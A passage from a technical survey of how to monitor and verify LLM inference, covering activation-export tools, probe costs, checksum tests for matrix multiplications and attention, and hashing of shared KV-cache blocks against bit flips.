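DMI-Lib separates copying an activation from exporting it. The programmer inserts a small module, called a HookPoint, at each array they want to read. The HookPoint returns its input unchanged and starts a GPU operation to copy it, instead of a Python callback, so the CUDA graph records the copy along with the rest of the model.

The operation copies the array into a ring buffer, a fixed region of GPU memory that the tool overwrites from the beginning once it reaches the end. The GPU then writes a short record of the array's position and length to memory that the CPU can read with little overhead. A CPU thread checks for these records, gathers several arrays and transfers them while the GPU continues computing. After the transfer, the CPU attaches the request number and layer name and sends everything to a database. The model waits for the database only if the buffer fills up.

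Yu and colleagues tested offline processing on an H100 with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, using 500 requests from each of two collections of real conversations. With seven hooks per layer (224 to 280 in total), DMI-Lib's overhead was 0.4–6.8%, compared with 34.0–59.8% for PyTorch hooks and 54.1–71.2% for NNsight. Splitting Qwen3-14B over several GPUs made little difference to DMI-Lib's overhead, which was then 1.7–3.3%. In a memory test with a 2 GB buffer, the largest batch that fitted on the GPU with Qwen3-14B fell from 124 requests to 116.

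These offline tests ran on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which vLLM-Lens's developers estimate to be about ten times slower than vLLM. Because the baseline is slower, the same amount of copying adds a smaller percentage to the running time. The online tests, which used vLLM 0.17.0, are a better guide to a deployed service. In those tests, exporting the residual stream of every layer with DMI-Lib added an average overhead of about 6% under moderate load. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

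A buffer helps only for a while if the GPU produces data faster than the link to the CPU can carry it. Yu and colleagues saw this when they ran prefill alone with all 325 hooks on, where a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. The hooks included the full attention scores, which required a slower attention method. The overhead was 575–726%, so the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. PyTorch hooks were only somewhat slower, with an overhead of 807%.

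To reduce overhead, the operator can switch off some of DMI-Lib's hooks or let the tool skip whole requests when the buffer is nearly full. Skipping requests cut the overhead in one overloaded run from 692% to 56%, but an integrity check would miss any tampering that showed up only in the skipped requests. The software is still a research preview, and ProjectDMX's *DMI* page lists support only for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

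### vLLM Hook before and after version 1

In the same online tests, at one request per second, vLLM Hook increased the wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252, and each later token took five to eight times as long. Yu and colleagues attribute this to copies that made the model wait and prevented it from replaying CUDA graphs. These figures are for version 0. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the page for that version, recommended capturing only the last token when that was enough, which kept the delay from growing with the length of the prompt.

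Version 1, which Ko and colleagues released in November 2026, instead sets aside a fixed buffer for each layer and records the copying in vLLM's CUDA graphs. Python hooks remain an option in eager mode. The plug-in can capture the residual stream, queries and keys. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining decoding overhead as small but give no measurements.

The closest evidence comes from two other systems, LMSM and OrigaMI, that read activations inside the graph. LMSM lost at most 3.6% of throughput. OrigaMI lost 1.84% on average in tests of nine applications on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, and some of those applications also changed activations. Both systems mostly keep the data on the GPU, so exporting every layer's activations through vLLM Hook would probably reduce throughput by more.

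Recording the copy in the graph makes checks slow to add or remove, because each change normally means recording the graphs again. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM with Llama 3.1 8B took 28 seconds, most of it spent on the graphs. OrigaMI avoids the restart by disabling individual operations in the recorded graph, which takes microseconds.

The table brings the designs together. The tests used different models, hardware and amounts of data, so small differences between rows mean little.

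| Design | What it can read | How the data leaves the model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch forward hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules | Python callback, usually with a copy that the model waits for | 34–60% offline |
| vLLM's extraction feature | Residual stream at chosen layers | Through a dummy draft model's cache | 20–42% in prefill |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | Copy inside the CUDA graph | Described as small, no figure given |
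| DMI-Lib | Most arrays, but not FlashAttention's scores | GPU ring buffer, then background export | 0.4–6.8% offline, about 6% online |
| LMSM | One chosen activation per monitor | GPU computes the verdict | Up to 3.6% |

### Why it is cheaper to reduce the data on the GPU

Schmitt-Ulms gives an example of how quickly the data adds up. Saving four layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, for a text of 8,192 tokens in a 16-bit format, takes

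$$8{,}192 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 268{,}435{,}456 \ \text{bytes}$$

or about 268 MB for one request. With all 32 blocks of the small Llama 3 it would be 2.1 GB.

An H100's memory can deliver about 3.35 TB per second, while its link to the CPU carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. At those speeds, the GPU can read the 268 MB in about 0.08 milliseconds, but sending it to the CPU takes about 4 milliseconds. If the wrapper needs only the sum of each vector, the GPU can add up the vector's 4,096 numbers and keep one 32-bit result. This reduces the data about 2,000-fold, from 268 MB to 131 KB, which takes a few microseconds to send.

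The saving disappears if the CPU has to fetch each result separately. LMSM can read individual features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that expresses a layer's computation as a large set of features. Its rules need 15 of the 163,840 features. When the CPU evaluated these rules, a busy server kept only 22% of its throughput, because the CPU and GPU had to wait for each other at every value. When the GPU evaluated them, the server kept more than 96%. OrigaMI sends its results to the CPU once per pass, when vLLM synchronises the CPU and GPU anyway.

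The GPU also has to perform the reduction, which can take a lot of computation. Blum and colleagues ran sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a much longer list of features. One layer's autoencoder added 2.6–9.1% to the time per token, and five added 13.5–42.8%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs, the five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB of memory on each GPU, which left less room for the KV cache and so for simultaneous requests. A checksum needs much less arithmetic and no large weight matrices of its own.

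Reducing the data also loses detail needed for diagnosis. Once the GPU reuses the memory, an operator who sees a wrong sum can't find which of the 4,096 numbers changed. Exporting full arrays for a small sample of requests would provide that detail for those requests without overloading the link.

### How reading can change the output

A passive hook returns the array it received unchanged, but inserting it can still alter the model's results slightly. Compilers speed up a model by fusing neighbouring operations into one kernel, which often keeps the intermediate numbers in 32-bit precision. A hook between two operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate array to memory in bfloat16 and read it back, which adds a rounding step.

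Suppose an intermediate value is 1.003 and the next operation adds 0.003. The fused kernel gets 1.006 and rounds it to 1.0078125, the nearest bfloat16 number. With a hook between the two operations, the GPU first rounds 1.003 to 1.0. Adding 0.003 gives 1.003, which rounds to 1.0 again.

Yu and colleagues compared the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without each hook. The output was bit-for-bit identical at most hook positions, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it in bfloat16, though not in 32-bit arithmetic. Blum and colleagues found that OrigaMI produced the same tokens as plain vLLM when its applications only read activations. This is a weaker result than bit-for-bit identical output, because small numerical changes often leave the chosen token the same.

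Before deployment, an operator can test whether the wrapper changes the model's outputs by running the model with and without it on a fixed setup. If the outputs differ, the operator should either take any reference values from a model with hooks in the same places or widen the check's tolerance to allow for the wrapper's effect.

### What probes cost in production

AI companies already read activations in commercial services, to detect misuse rather than tampering. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public version of Gemini. The model computes the activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. They estimate that the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the same prompt. A combined system that used a language model only when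 the probe's result was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model every time.

Anthropic has reported similar results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company used separate models to screen inputs and outputs, which added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) examines linear probes instead. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 54 billion per token, which is about 140,000 times as many.

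Both companies' probe estimates count arithmetic but omit the overhead of getting activations to the probe. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a complete system at Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token processed by Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. In the serving engine SGLang, with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced output throughput by 0.6%. This figure excludes the cost of the additional GPU that ran the probe.

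## Can checksums show that a layer was computed correctly?

Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a transformer, and a checksum can test one without repeating it. The test compares two sets of totals that must agree if the multiplication was right. It takes little arithmetic and reliably detects large errors, but it misses errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding. The other operations in a layer need a different check.

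### The row-sum test

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of activations $A$, with one row per token, by a weight matrix $B$ to get $C = AB$. Let $e$ be a column of ones, so that multiplying any matrix by $e$ adds up each of its rows. A product of three matrices doesn't depend on which pair comes first, so

$$Ce = (AB)e = A(Be)$$

The left side sums each row of the finished output. The right side sums each row of the weights and multiplies $A$ by the resulting column. Each side gives one total per token. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced this test in 1984 and called it algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

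For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $C$ sum to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ sum to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by those sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 22 in the first row of $C$ to 24, that row sums to 43 instead of 41, and the check flags it.

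A second set of totals makes it possible to locate and repair the error. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes the usual method, which multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. The first row of $C$ should then give 19 + 2 × 22 = 63, but the corrupted row gives 67. The weighted total is off by 4 and the plain total by 2. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 2 from the 24 restores the 22. This works only if the row contains a single error.

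If $A$ has $M$ rows and $K$ columns and $B$ has $N$ columns, the full product takes $MKN$ multiplications. The check takes $KN$ additions to sum the rows of $B$, $MK$ multiplications to apply $A$, and $MN$ additions to sum the rows of $C$. The weights stay the same during service, so a wrapper can compute $Be$ once and keep it. The down-projection in the small Llama 3 turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, which takes about 58.7 million multiplications per token. With $Be$ stored, the check takes about 18,000 operations per token.

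The proportional increase in running time is much larger. A checksum adds memory accesses, and Huang and colleagues point out that memory access already limits the speed of most language-model inference. On Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, Gao and colleagues' checked multiplications took 11.98% longer on average than unchecked ones. Running each multiplication redundantly and comparing the results added more than 200% to the time.

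### Errors that cancel

If the 19 becomes 21 and the 22 becomes 20, the first row still sums to 41 and the corrupted product passes the check. Random hardware faults rarely cancel exactly, but a dishonest operator of a remote machine could choose errors that do.

Freivalds' test prevents this by replacing the ones with random numbers that the machine doing the multiplication doesn't know. Suppose the verifier draws 1 and 3. The correct first row gives 19 + 3 × 22 = 85, and the corrupted row gives 21 + 3 × 20 = 81. These two errors change the total by $2r_1 - 2r_2$, which is zero only if the random numbers are equal. If the verifier draws each from 1,000 possible values, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing language-model computation, gives the general rule for exact arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements. A wrong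 product passes with a probability of at most one divided by the number of elements.

Activations are floating-point numbers, so the rule doesn't apply directly. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws the random numbers from a normal distribution and allows for rounding. The chance of missing an error still falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, at a rate that depends on the size of the error and the precision of the arithmetic.

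The test saves no work when the verifier checks a single vector multiplied by a matrix, as happens when a model generates text for one user. *Maverick* explains that combining the matrix with the random numbers takes about as much work as the original multiplication. Since the weights are fixed, the verifier can do that step in advance and keep both the random numbers and the result secret, as in *Slalom* (2018).

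### Why the classical tolerance fails in bfloat16

The two sides of the checksum rarely agree exactly, even on healthy hardware, because they add the numbers in different orders and round at different points. The classical rule reports a fault only if some row differs by more than

$$K u \, \|A\|_\infty \|B\|_\infty$$

where $u$ is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format, and each norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest row total of absolute values in the matrix. Each output entry is a sum of $K$ products. If every step can introduce a relative error of up to $u$, the total error is at most about $Ku$. This approximation requires $Ku$ to be no more than 0.01.

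In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) calculated $Ku$ for sums of 4,096 products. It is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, 4 in float16 and 32 in bfloat16. The float16 and bfloat16 values are far outside the range in which the derivation holds. When the researchers ran the check in bfloat16 anyway, it flagged machines that had passed all their hardware tests.

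The classical rule also assumes that the computer rounds to the short format after every addition. Modern GPUs keep the running sum in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 once, at the end. Gao and colleagues found that the relative difference between the two totals is then at most about $u$, or 0.8% in bfloat16, however large the matrices are. Their method, V-ABFT, combines this constant with the average, largest and smallest value in each row of $A$ and $B$. From those it estimates how widely the values in a row vary, using the fact that the variance of any set of numbers with mean $\mu$ satisfies

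$$\sigma^2 \le (\max - \mu)(\mu - \min)$$

The wrapper can therefore set a separate tolerance for every token without a slow statistical calculation. In bfloat16, V-ABFT's tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method, A-ABFT. V-ABFT raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration.

For matrices with 128 rows and sums of 1,024 products, V-ABFT detected every bit flip in the top four exponent bits and more than 99.8% in the fifth. It detected between 0% and 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, depending on how the values were distributed. These rates may cover only flips from 0 to 1, which make a number larger, since the results for one type of matrix leave out the two exponent bits that would already have been 1 in every entry.

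### Checking before the final rounding

A checksum can detect much smaller errors if it uses the 32-bit sums before the GPU rounds them. Gao and colleagues estimate that the tolerance can then be about 1,000 times smaller. Their version needs a custom kernel that performs the multiplication and the check together, but many operators would rather keep the GPU maker's own kernels.

Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, check the product without changing the kernel. Their tool, FP-Sketch, has the standard library output the product in 32 bits and checks it before rounding. The larger output takes longer to move through memory. On an H100, they estimate that this adds 11% to the time for a multiplication with sums of 4,096 products, and 3.1% for sums of 14,336, the length in Llama 3's down-projection.

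FP-Sketch assigns each row and column of the product to a random group, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and compares each group's total with the expected total. If a group's total is wrong, position-weighted totals show where the error is. Because the groups separate the errors, the tool can locate several at once, and it recomputes each suspect entry before reporting it. On error-free products, the first comparison took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds and the multiplications took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds, so checking the smallest products took longer than computing them.

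### Calibrating the tolerance by measurement

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead of deriving a limit for them. Khosla multiplied pairs of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16 on a Tesla T4 GPU and calculated, for each row,

$$r_i = \frac{|(Ce)_i - (A(Be))_i|}{(|A|\,|B|\,e)_i}$$

The bars in the denominator take the absolute value of every entry, so positive and negative numbers can't cancel and make the denominator tiny. The calculation of $r_i$ used 64-bit arithmetic, so it added almost no rounding error.

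About 20,000 multiplications on hardware with no injected faults gave 79.9 million row values. The goal was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so a single row can exceed the threshold only about once in four billion times, which is too rare to measure directly. Khosla therefore fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 1% of the row values and extrapolated to a threshold of $3.14 \times 10^{-6}$. Fitting the largest 0.1% instead gave a threshold only 6% higher.

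Khosla then flipped bits in finished products. The table gives the number of detected cases out of 200.

| Position of the flipped bits | 1 flip | 2 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 156 | 189 | 200 |
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 | 193 | 200 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 | 179 | 196 |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 | 17 | 24 |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (76%), below the 90% minimum for success that Khosla had set before collecting data. It caught none of the 600 cases with flips in the lowest mantissa bits, which hold a number's least significant digits.

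A rough calculation explains the pattern. Entries in these products are typically about 21 in size, and the threshold allows a row total to be off by about 13. A flip in the lowest mantissa bits changes an entry by at most about 3%, which is less than 1 for a typical entry, so it passes. A sign flip can pass if the entry is small. For example, turning 6 into −6 changes the total by 12. An exponent flip can pass if it makes the number smaller. In bfloat16, the highest exponent bit of any number of size 2 or more is already 1, so flipping it turns 10 into almost zero and changes the total by only 10.

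Rounding the stored output also explains the size of the tolerance. A typical clean row in Khosla's data was off by about 1.5, the error expected from rounding 4,096 entries of this size to bfloat16. Checking the 32-bit sums before rounding would remove most of that error.

Khosla made two mistakes that others building such a check could repeat. An early version compared only the sum of all the row totals. It missed all 1,800 cases of flipped sign and mantissa bits, because the noise from 4,096 rows hid the error in one. The second mistake involved errors large enough to make $r_i$ infinite or undefined. Such a value is a clear sign of a fault, but the code treated some of them as below the threshold, which lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

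A threshold calibrated this way applies only to the setup that produced it. Khosla used one GPU model and random matrices, and a real model's activations can be distributed very differently. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a proposal for specifying what GPU programs should compute, calls it circular to set a tolerance from the measured error of one implementation. Here, if a GPU was already faulty during calibration, its errors would raise the threshold it is later checked against. Calibrating on several machines and comparing the results would reduce that risk.

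### A cheaper test on each output

A wrapper can also limit how large each output may be, based on the sizes of the inputs and weights. Each entry of $C$ is the inner product of a row of $A$ and a column of $B$, meaning the sum of their products term by term. An inner product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so

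$$|C_{ij}| = \|a_i\| \, \|b_j\| \, |\cos\theta| \le \|a_i\| \, \|b_j\|$$

where $\|a_i\|$ is the length of row $i$, the square root of the sum of its squares. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, the row (1, 2) has length 2.24 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so their entry can't exceed 22.4. The correct value of 22 passes, and the corrupted value of 24 fails.

Storing a separate limit for every entry takes a lot of memory. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham et al., 2026) uses a single limit for the whole product, equal to the length of the longest row times the length of the longest column. In the example, the limit is 5 × 10 = 50, so the 24 passes.

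Even the separate limits are loose for long vectors. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is typically about 1/64 of the limit. An ordinary activation would have to grow about 64-fold to exceed the limit. Flipping any of the top five exponent bits in bfloat16 from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by at least 256, so the limit usually detects those flips. It can't detect a flipped sign, because the number's size stays the same.

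Altenbernd and colleagues tested the limit against V-ABFT on four dense models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Llama families. They replaced the linear layers with versions that compute the same function and check the result. The prompts were 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 reading-comprehension questions. In each run, they chose a block of 64 × 64 outputs from one layer and flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 of them to imitate a fault that affects neighbouring values. They then compared the generated tokens with those from a fault-free run.

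On average, the limit kept 99% of V-ABFT's ability to detect faults, but V-ABFT itself missed some faults that changed the answer. Neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's tolerance may be loose in these layers too, so both methods catch the same large errors.

The limit did much worse in the router of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, where it kept only 55% of V-ABFT's detection ability. This router scores eight experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. A small error can change the order of the scores without making any of them unusually large. V-ABFT probably does better here because its tolerance, unlike the single limit, becomes tighter when a layer has few outputs.

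In tests on Qwen2.5 models, the limit slowed inference by less than 5%, and by almost nothing on the two larger models, while checksums slowed it by 6–13%. The difference nearly disappeared with 64 simultaneous requests. These figures exclude the time needed to calculate the tolerances. In a separate measurement using unoptimised Python code, that calculation took about a third as long for the limit as for V-ABFT. A wrapper can shorten it for both methods by calculating the part that depends on the weights in advance.

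### Faulty machines in production

Khosla and Altenbernd's group both flipped bits on purpose, whereas Ma and colleagues used 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent data corruption. They trained an eight-block model on these servers in 32-bit arithmetic, with the classical checksum test on every linear layer. The test raised frequent alarms on one server and few or none on the other 14.

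The servers did produce errors in other experiments. When Ma and colleagues trained a similar model in bfloat16 and compared every attention and feed-forward result with that of a healthy server, 12 of the 15 servers gave wrong values. The worst server got about 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass wrong, while another got about four in a billion wrong. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods when every result was correct.

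The checksums may have missed the errors because the tolerance was too large. On one server, 0.48% of the attention outputs were wrong, by an average factor of up to 1,120. Ma and colleagues estimate that even if all those errors fell in a single row, the row's total would change only about fivefold, which would probably still pass. Gao and colleagues put classical tolerances of this kind at 10,000 to 100,000 times the actual rounding error. A calibrated threshold might have caught more errors, but Ma and colleagues didn't try one.

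The checksums may also have prevented some of the errors, which makes it hard to say how many they missed. These defects appear more often when the processor is working hard, and the extra checksum steps left it idle more of the time. One server rarely produced errors when the researchers compared every intermediate result, but produced them at every training step when they compared less often.

Some errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating the computation may be the best way to detect such faults reliably.

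Real faults can also cause much smaller errors than injected ones. Most injection experiments flip a bit in a finished output, but a hardware fault can occur while the processor is still adding up the products. Suppose the running total is 1 when a fault halves it, and the remaining products add another 20. The result is 20.5 instead of 21, an error of about 2%. Halving the finished output would have given 10.5, an error of 50%.

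Napolean and colleagues measured this effect by flipping bits in the running sums on a GPU. The resulting errors were often only 2–9% of the size of a typical entry. FP-Sketch had located every error injected into finished products, but with the same settings it located only 55% of these smaller errors. It found all of them after the researchers adjusted it for their size, which was possible because it checks the 32-bit product, whereas rounding to bfloat16 would hide many of them. Detection rates measured by flipping bits in finished outputs therefore probably overstate how well checksums catch faults in the running sums.

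### Checksums for attention

The row-sum test works for the layers that produce the queries, keys and values, and for the attention step's output projection, because these are all ordinary matrix multiplications. The attention calculation in between is harder to check because FlashAttention never stores the scores as a complete array. Altenbernd and colleagues didn't test this part, and FP-Sketch can't check it.

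Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, found an identity that works inside the fused operation. For one query, the output is a weighted sum of the value vectors, with proportions $p_k$. Adding up the numbers in the output gives

$$\sum_d o_d = \sum_k p_k \Big( \sum_d v_{kd} \Big)$$

so the total of the output must equal the weighted sum of the totals of the value vectors. With proportions of 0.25 and 0.75 and value vectors (1, 3) and (2, 6), the output is (1.75, 5.25), which sums to 7. The value vectors sum to 4 and 8, and 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 is also 7. In practice, the method adds one extra number to each value vector, its total, and lets the attention loop process it along with the rest.

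Titopoulos and colleagues designed this check for a specialised chip, where it added about 5% to the area and less than 1.9% to the energy use. To test it, they flipped one bit at a time during the first attention layer of four models. The check detected 96.9–98.9% of the faults and missed 0.3–0.5%. In the remaining cases, the fault hit the checking circuit and caused a false alarm.

These rates are surprisingly high, because the identity holds even when the proportions are wrong. If a fault changes a score, the output and the checksum both use the wrong proportion and still agree. The experiment included faults in the stored queries, which would change the scores. A wrapper that used the identity should therefore check the scores separately. On a GPU, the method would also require a modified attention kernel.

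### Protecting only the most sensitive layers

Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by adding checksums to only two layers in each block, the attention step's output projection and the feed-forward down-projection. They chose layers that keep the vector the same width or shrink it, because their earlier experiments suggested that errors there do the most harm. On four tasks, this prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. They estimated the overhead from the two layers' share of the matrix arithmetic, about 31%, and didn't measure the running time.

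Napolean and colleagues got a similar result by protecting only the down-projections of Llama 2 7B. With 2,048 flipped bits, FP-Sketch removed 99.4% of the damage to the model's predictions in bfloat16 and 99.9% in float16.

A mixture-of-experts router is another good place for a checksum. It does a tiny share of the model's arithmetic, so the checksum adds little computation, and the less compute-intensive Cauchy–Schwarz limit works poorly there. An operator could use checksums for the router and the down-projections, and the Cauchy–Schwarz limit for the other linear layers.

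Adding checksums to only some layers works better for catching hardware defects than for catching dishonest operators. Altenbernd and colleagues note that a defective processor may make errors in many layers, so checking even a few has a good chance of revealing it. But the operator of a remote machine could tamper with only the unchecked layers.

### Correct products of altered numbers

A checksum tests only whether $C$ is the product of the $A$ and $B$ that the check reads. Suppose hostile software changes the first row of $A$ from (1, 2) to (1, 3) before the layer runs. The first row of the output becomes (26, 30), which sums to 56. The other side of the check gives 1 × 11 + 3 × 15, which is also 56, so the altered activation passes.

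The solution for weights, as described earlier, is for the wrapper to use row sums calculated from a trusted copy before the model goes into service.

Each pass computes new activations, so no reference checksum exists in advance. The wrapper would have to record a checksum as soon as one operation produces an array and verify it when the next operation reads it. That detects changes made between the two operations, but not an error made by an operation that has no check of its own, such as normalisation or the feed-forward step's non-linear function. If such an operation produces wrong values, the next multiplication takes them as its input and its checksum still passes.

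## How can stored keys and values be protected from alteration?

Keys and values should not change while they are in the KV cache, so a wrapper can check them for an exact match. It hashes the data when the engine stores it and again when a request reads it. If the hashes differ, the data has changed. This check detects a flip in the lowest mantissa bit as reliably as one in the exponent, whereas a checksum on a matrix product would miss the mantissa flip.

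### How prefix caching spreads an error

vLLM divides the cache into blocks that each hold 16 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a block contains the keys and values of those tokens for all 36 layers, which take up 2.25 MiB. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, explain that vLLM never rewrites a full block, but only by convention. The GPU memory stays writable, so a fault or another program can still change it.

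Requests that share text through prefix caching usually share the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. vLLM keeps a single physical copy of the cached blocks for that text, so every later request that begins with the same text will reuse an altered block.

vLLM already uses hashes to find these blocks, but they don't protect the contents. It hashes a block's tokens together with the hash of the block before, so a match means that the whole text up to that point is the same. If a bit flips in the stored numbers, the tokens stay the same and so does the hash.

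### What one flipped bit does to the answers

Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in the shared blocks of a Qwen3-8B model running on vLLM. They altered values rather than keys because an altered value goes straight into the output of the attention step. They tested each of the 16 bit positions in a bfloat16 number 150 times, spread over five batch sizes, for a total of 2,400 trials. Without a flip, the model's answers matched token for token, so any change came from the flip.

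The share of answers that changed ranged from 20% for the lowest mantissa bit to 92% for the highest exponent bit. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the answers stayed coherent in more than 99% of trials. In one case, a suggestion to label a picture of an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The other three positions, the top exponent bits, accounted for 175 of the 176 cases in which answers became repetitive or incoherent.

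In 240 further runs on two models, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests one after another. The share of changed answers stayed about the same across the 100 requests, and the altered block never left the cache. In a separate test, requests that began with a different text received exactly the same answers as before.

A changed answer can still be right, so Yamamoto and Matsuura's follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), reports how many correct answers became wrong. The table gives their results for flips of the highest mantissa bit at 30 random places in the shared blocks.

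| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The TriviaQA figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. The figure was 47% when the researchers read the answers themselves. Nearly half of the harmed MMLU-Pro answers lacked a required closing tag, so a simple format check would have caught them. Some of the MMLU-Pro errors might have happened anyway, since changing only how the requests were batched made 1.5% of the answers wrong.

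These small losses fit the LLMFI experiments, in which Huang and colleagues found the cache generally more resilient to flipped bits than the weights. But unlike a weight fault, which shows up in every user's answers, a flip in a shared block affects only requests with that prefix, and most of their answers remain correct. The harm falls almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong without any fault. On TriviaQA, 11% of the questions accounted for all the harm. The wrong answers therefore look like ordinary mistakes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the blocks instead of monitoring the output.

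The total harm depends on how long a block stays in use. vLLM evicts the least recently used blocks first, so a popular system prompt can stay cached for a long time. The follow-up cites records from a large cloud provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but system prompt blocks stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

The researchers made all these flips in software. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can use Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen block of a long-lived shared prefix. vLLM's maintainers declined the researchers' proposed patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. A hardware fault could cause the same damage by accident, but at a random place in memory.

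### Hashing each block

The patch adds about 100 lines of code to vLLM. When a shared block is full, the patch copies its keys and values to the CPU, computes a hash over all layers and stores the hash with vLLM's record of the block. vLLM lists a block as available slightly before the GPU has finished writing it, so the patch waits for the model's pass to end before computing the hash.

Whenever a new request matches the block, the software hashes the data again and compares the result with the stored hash. If they agree, the request uses the block. If they differ, the engine evicts the block and recomputes it from the tokens with one prefill pass. The new block may differ from the original by harmless rounding, so the software has to store a new hash.

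Yamamoto and Matsuura used SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. They note that a faster, simpler hash would be enough to detect bit flips, because the flips aren't chosen to produce a matching code. In 120 trials, the check detected every flip before a request used the block, and it raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips.

The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference the researchers attribute to measurement noise. However, the test conditions made the check's overhead look small. The model handled one request at a time, on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. Each request reused only about six blocks, or 13.5 MiB, and the model then took up to nine seconds to generate an answer, so even a noticeable delay at the start would barely have changed the average speed.

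On an ordinary server, the data would have to cross the slow link between the GPU and the CPU. A 2,000-token system prompt fills 125 blocks, or about 295 MB for this model, and an H100 would take about 4.6 milliseconds to send that much for every request. Computing the hash on the GPU would avoid the transfer, but Yamamoto and Matsuura haven't implemented this.

### What the hash misses

Like any comparison with an earlier copy, the hash can't reveal a key that was already wrong when the software hashed it. The error may come from a faulty processor or from a bit that flips after the GPU writes the block but before the software hashes it. A request can even match and use a new block during that interval.

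The check also leaves a gap between testing a block and using it, because the check runs on the CPU when the engine schedules a request, and the GPU reads the block a little later. A flip during that gap affects the requests in that batch, but the check detects it the next time a request matches the block. This limits the damage to one batch, instead of letting it grow for as long as the block stays in the cache.

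A long answer widens this gap, because the model rereads the cache at every decode step but the software checks a shared block only when a request first matches it. The software doesn't check blocks that a request fills for itself unless another request later reuses them. Checking the whole cache at every step would mean reading it twice for each token, which would slow decoding considerably because memory access already limits its speed.

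### Intact data from the wrong model

A block can pass the hash test and still be wrong for the request that reads it. Large services often keep a shared store of cached blocks so that one machine can reuse what another computed. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that these stores often look up blocks by their tokens and the model's name alone. Two machines may run the same base model with different adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise it for a task). If both receive the same prompt, the second can load keys and values that the first computed with a different adapter.

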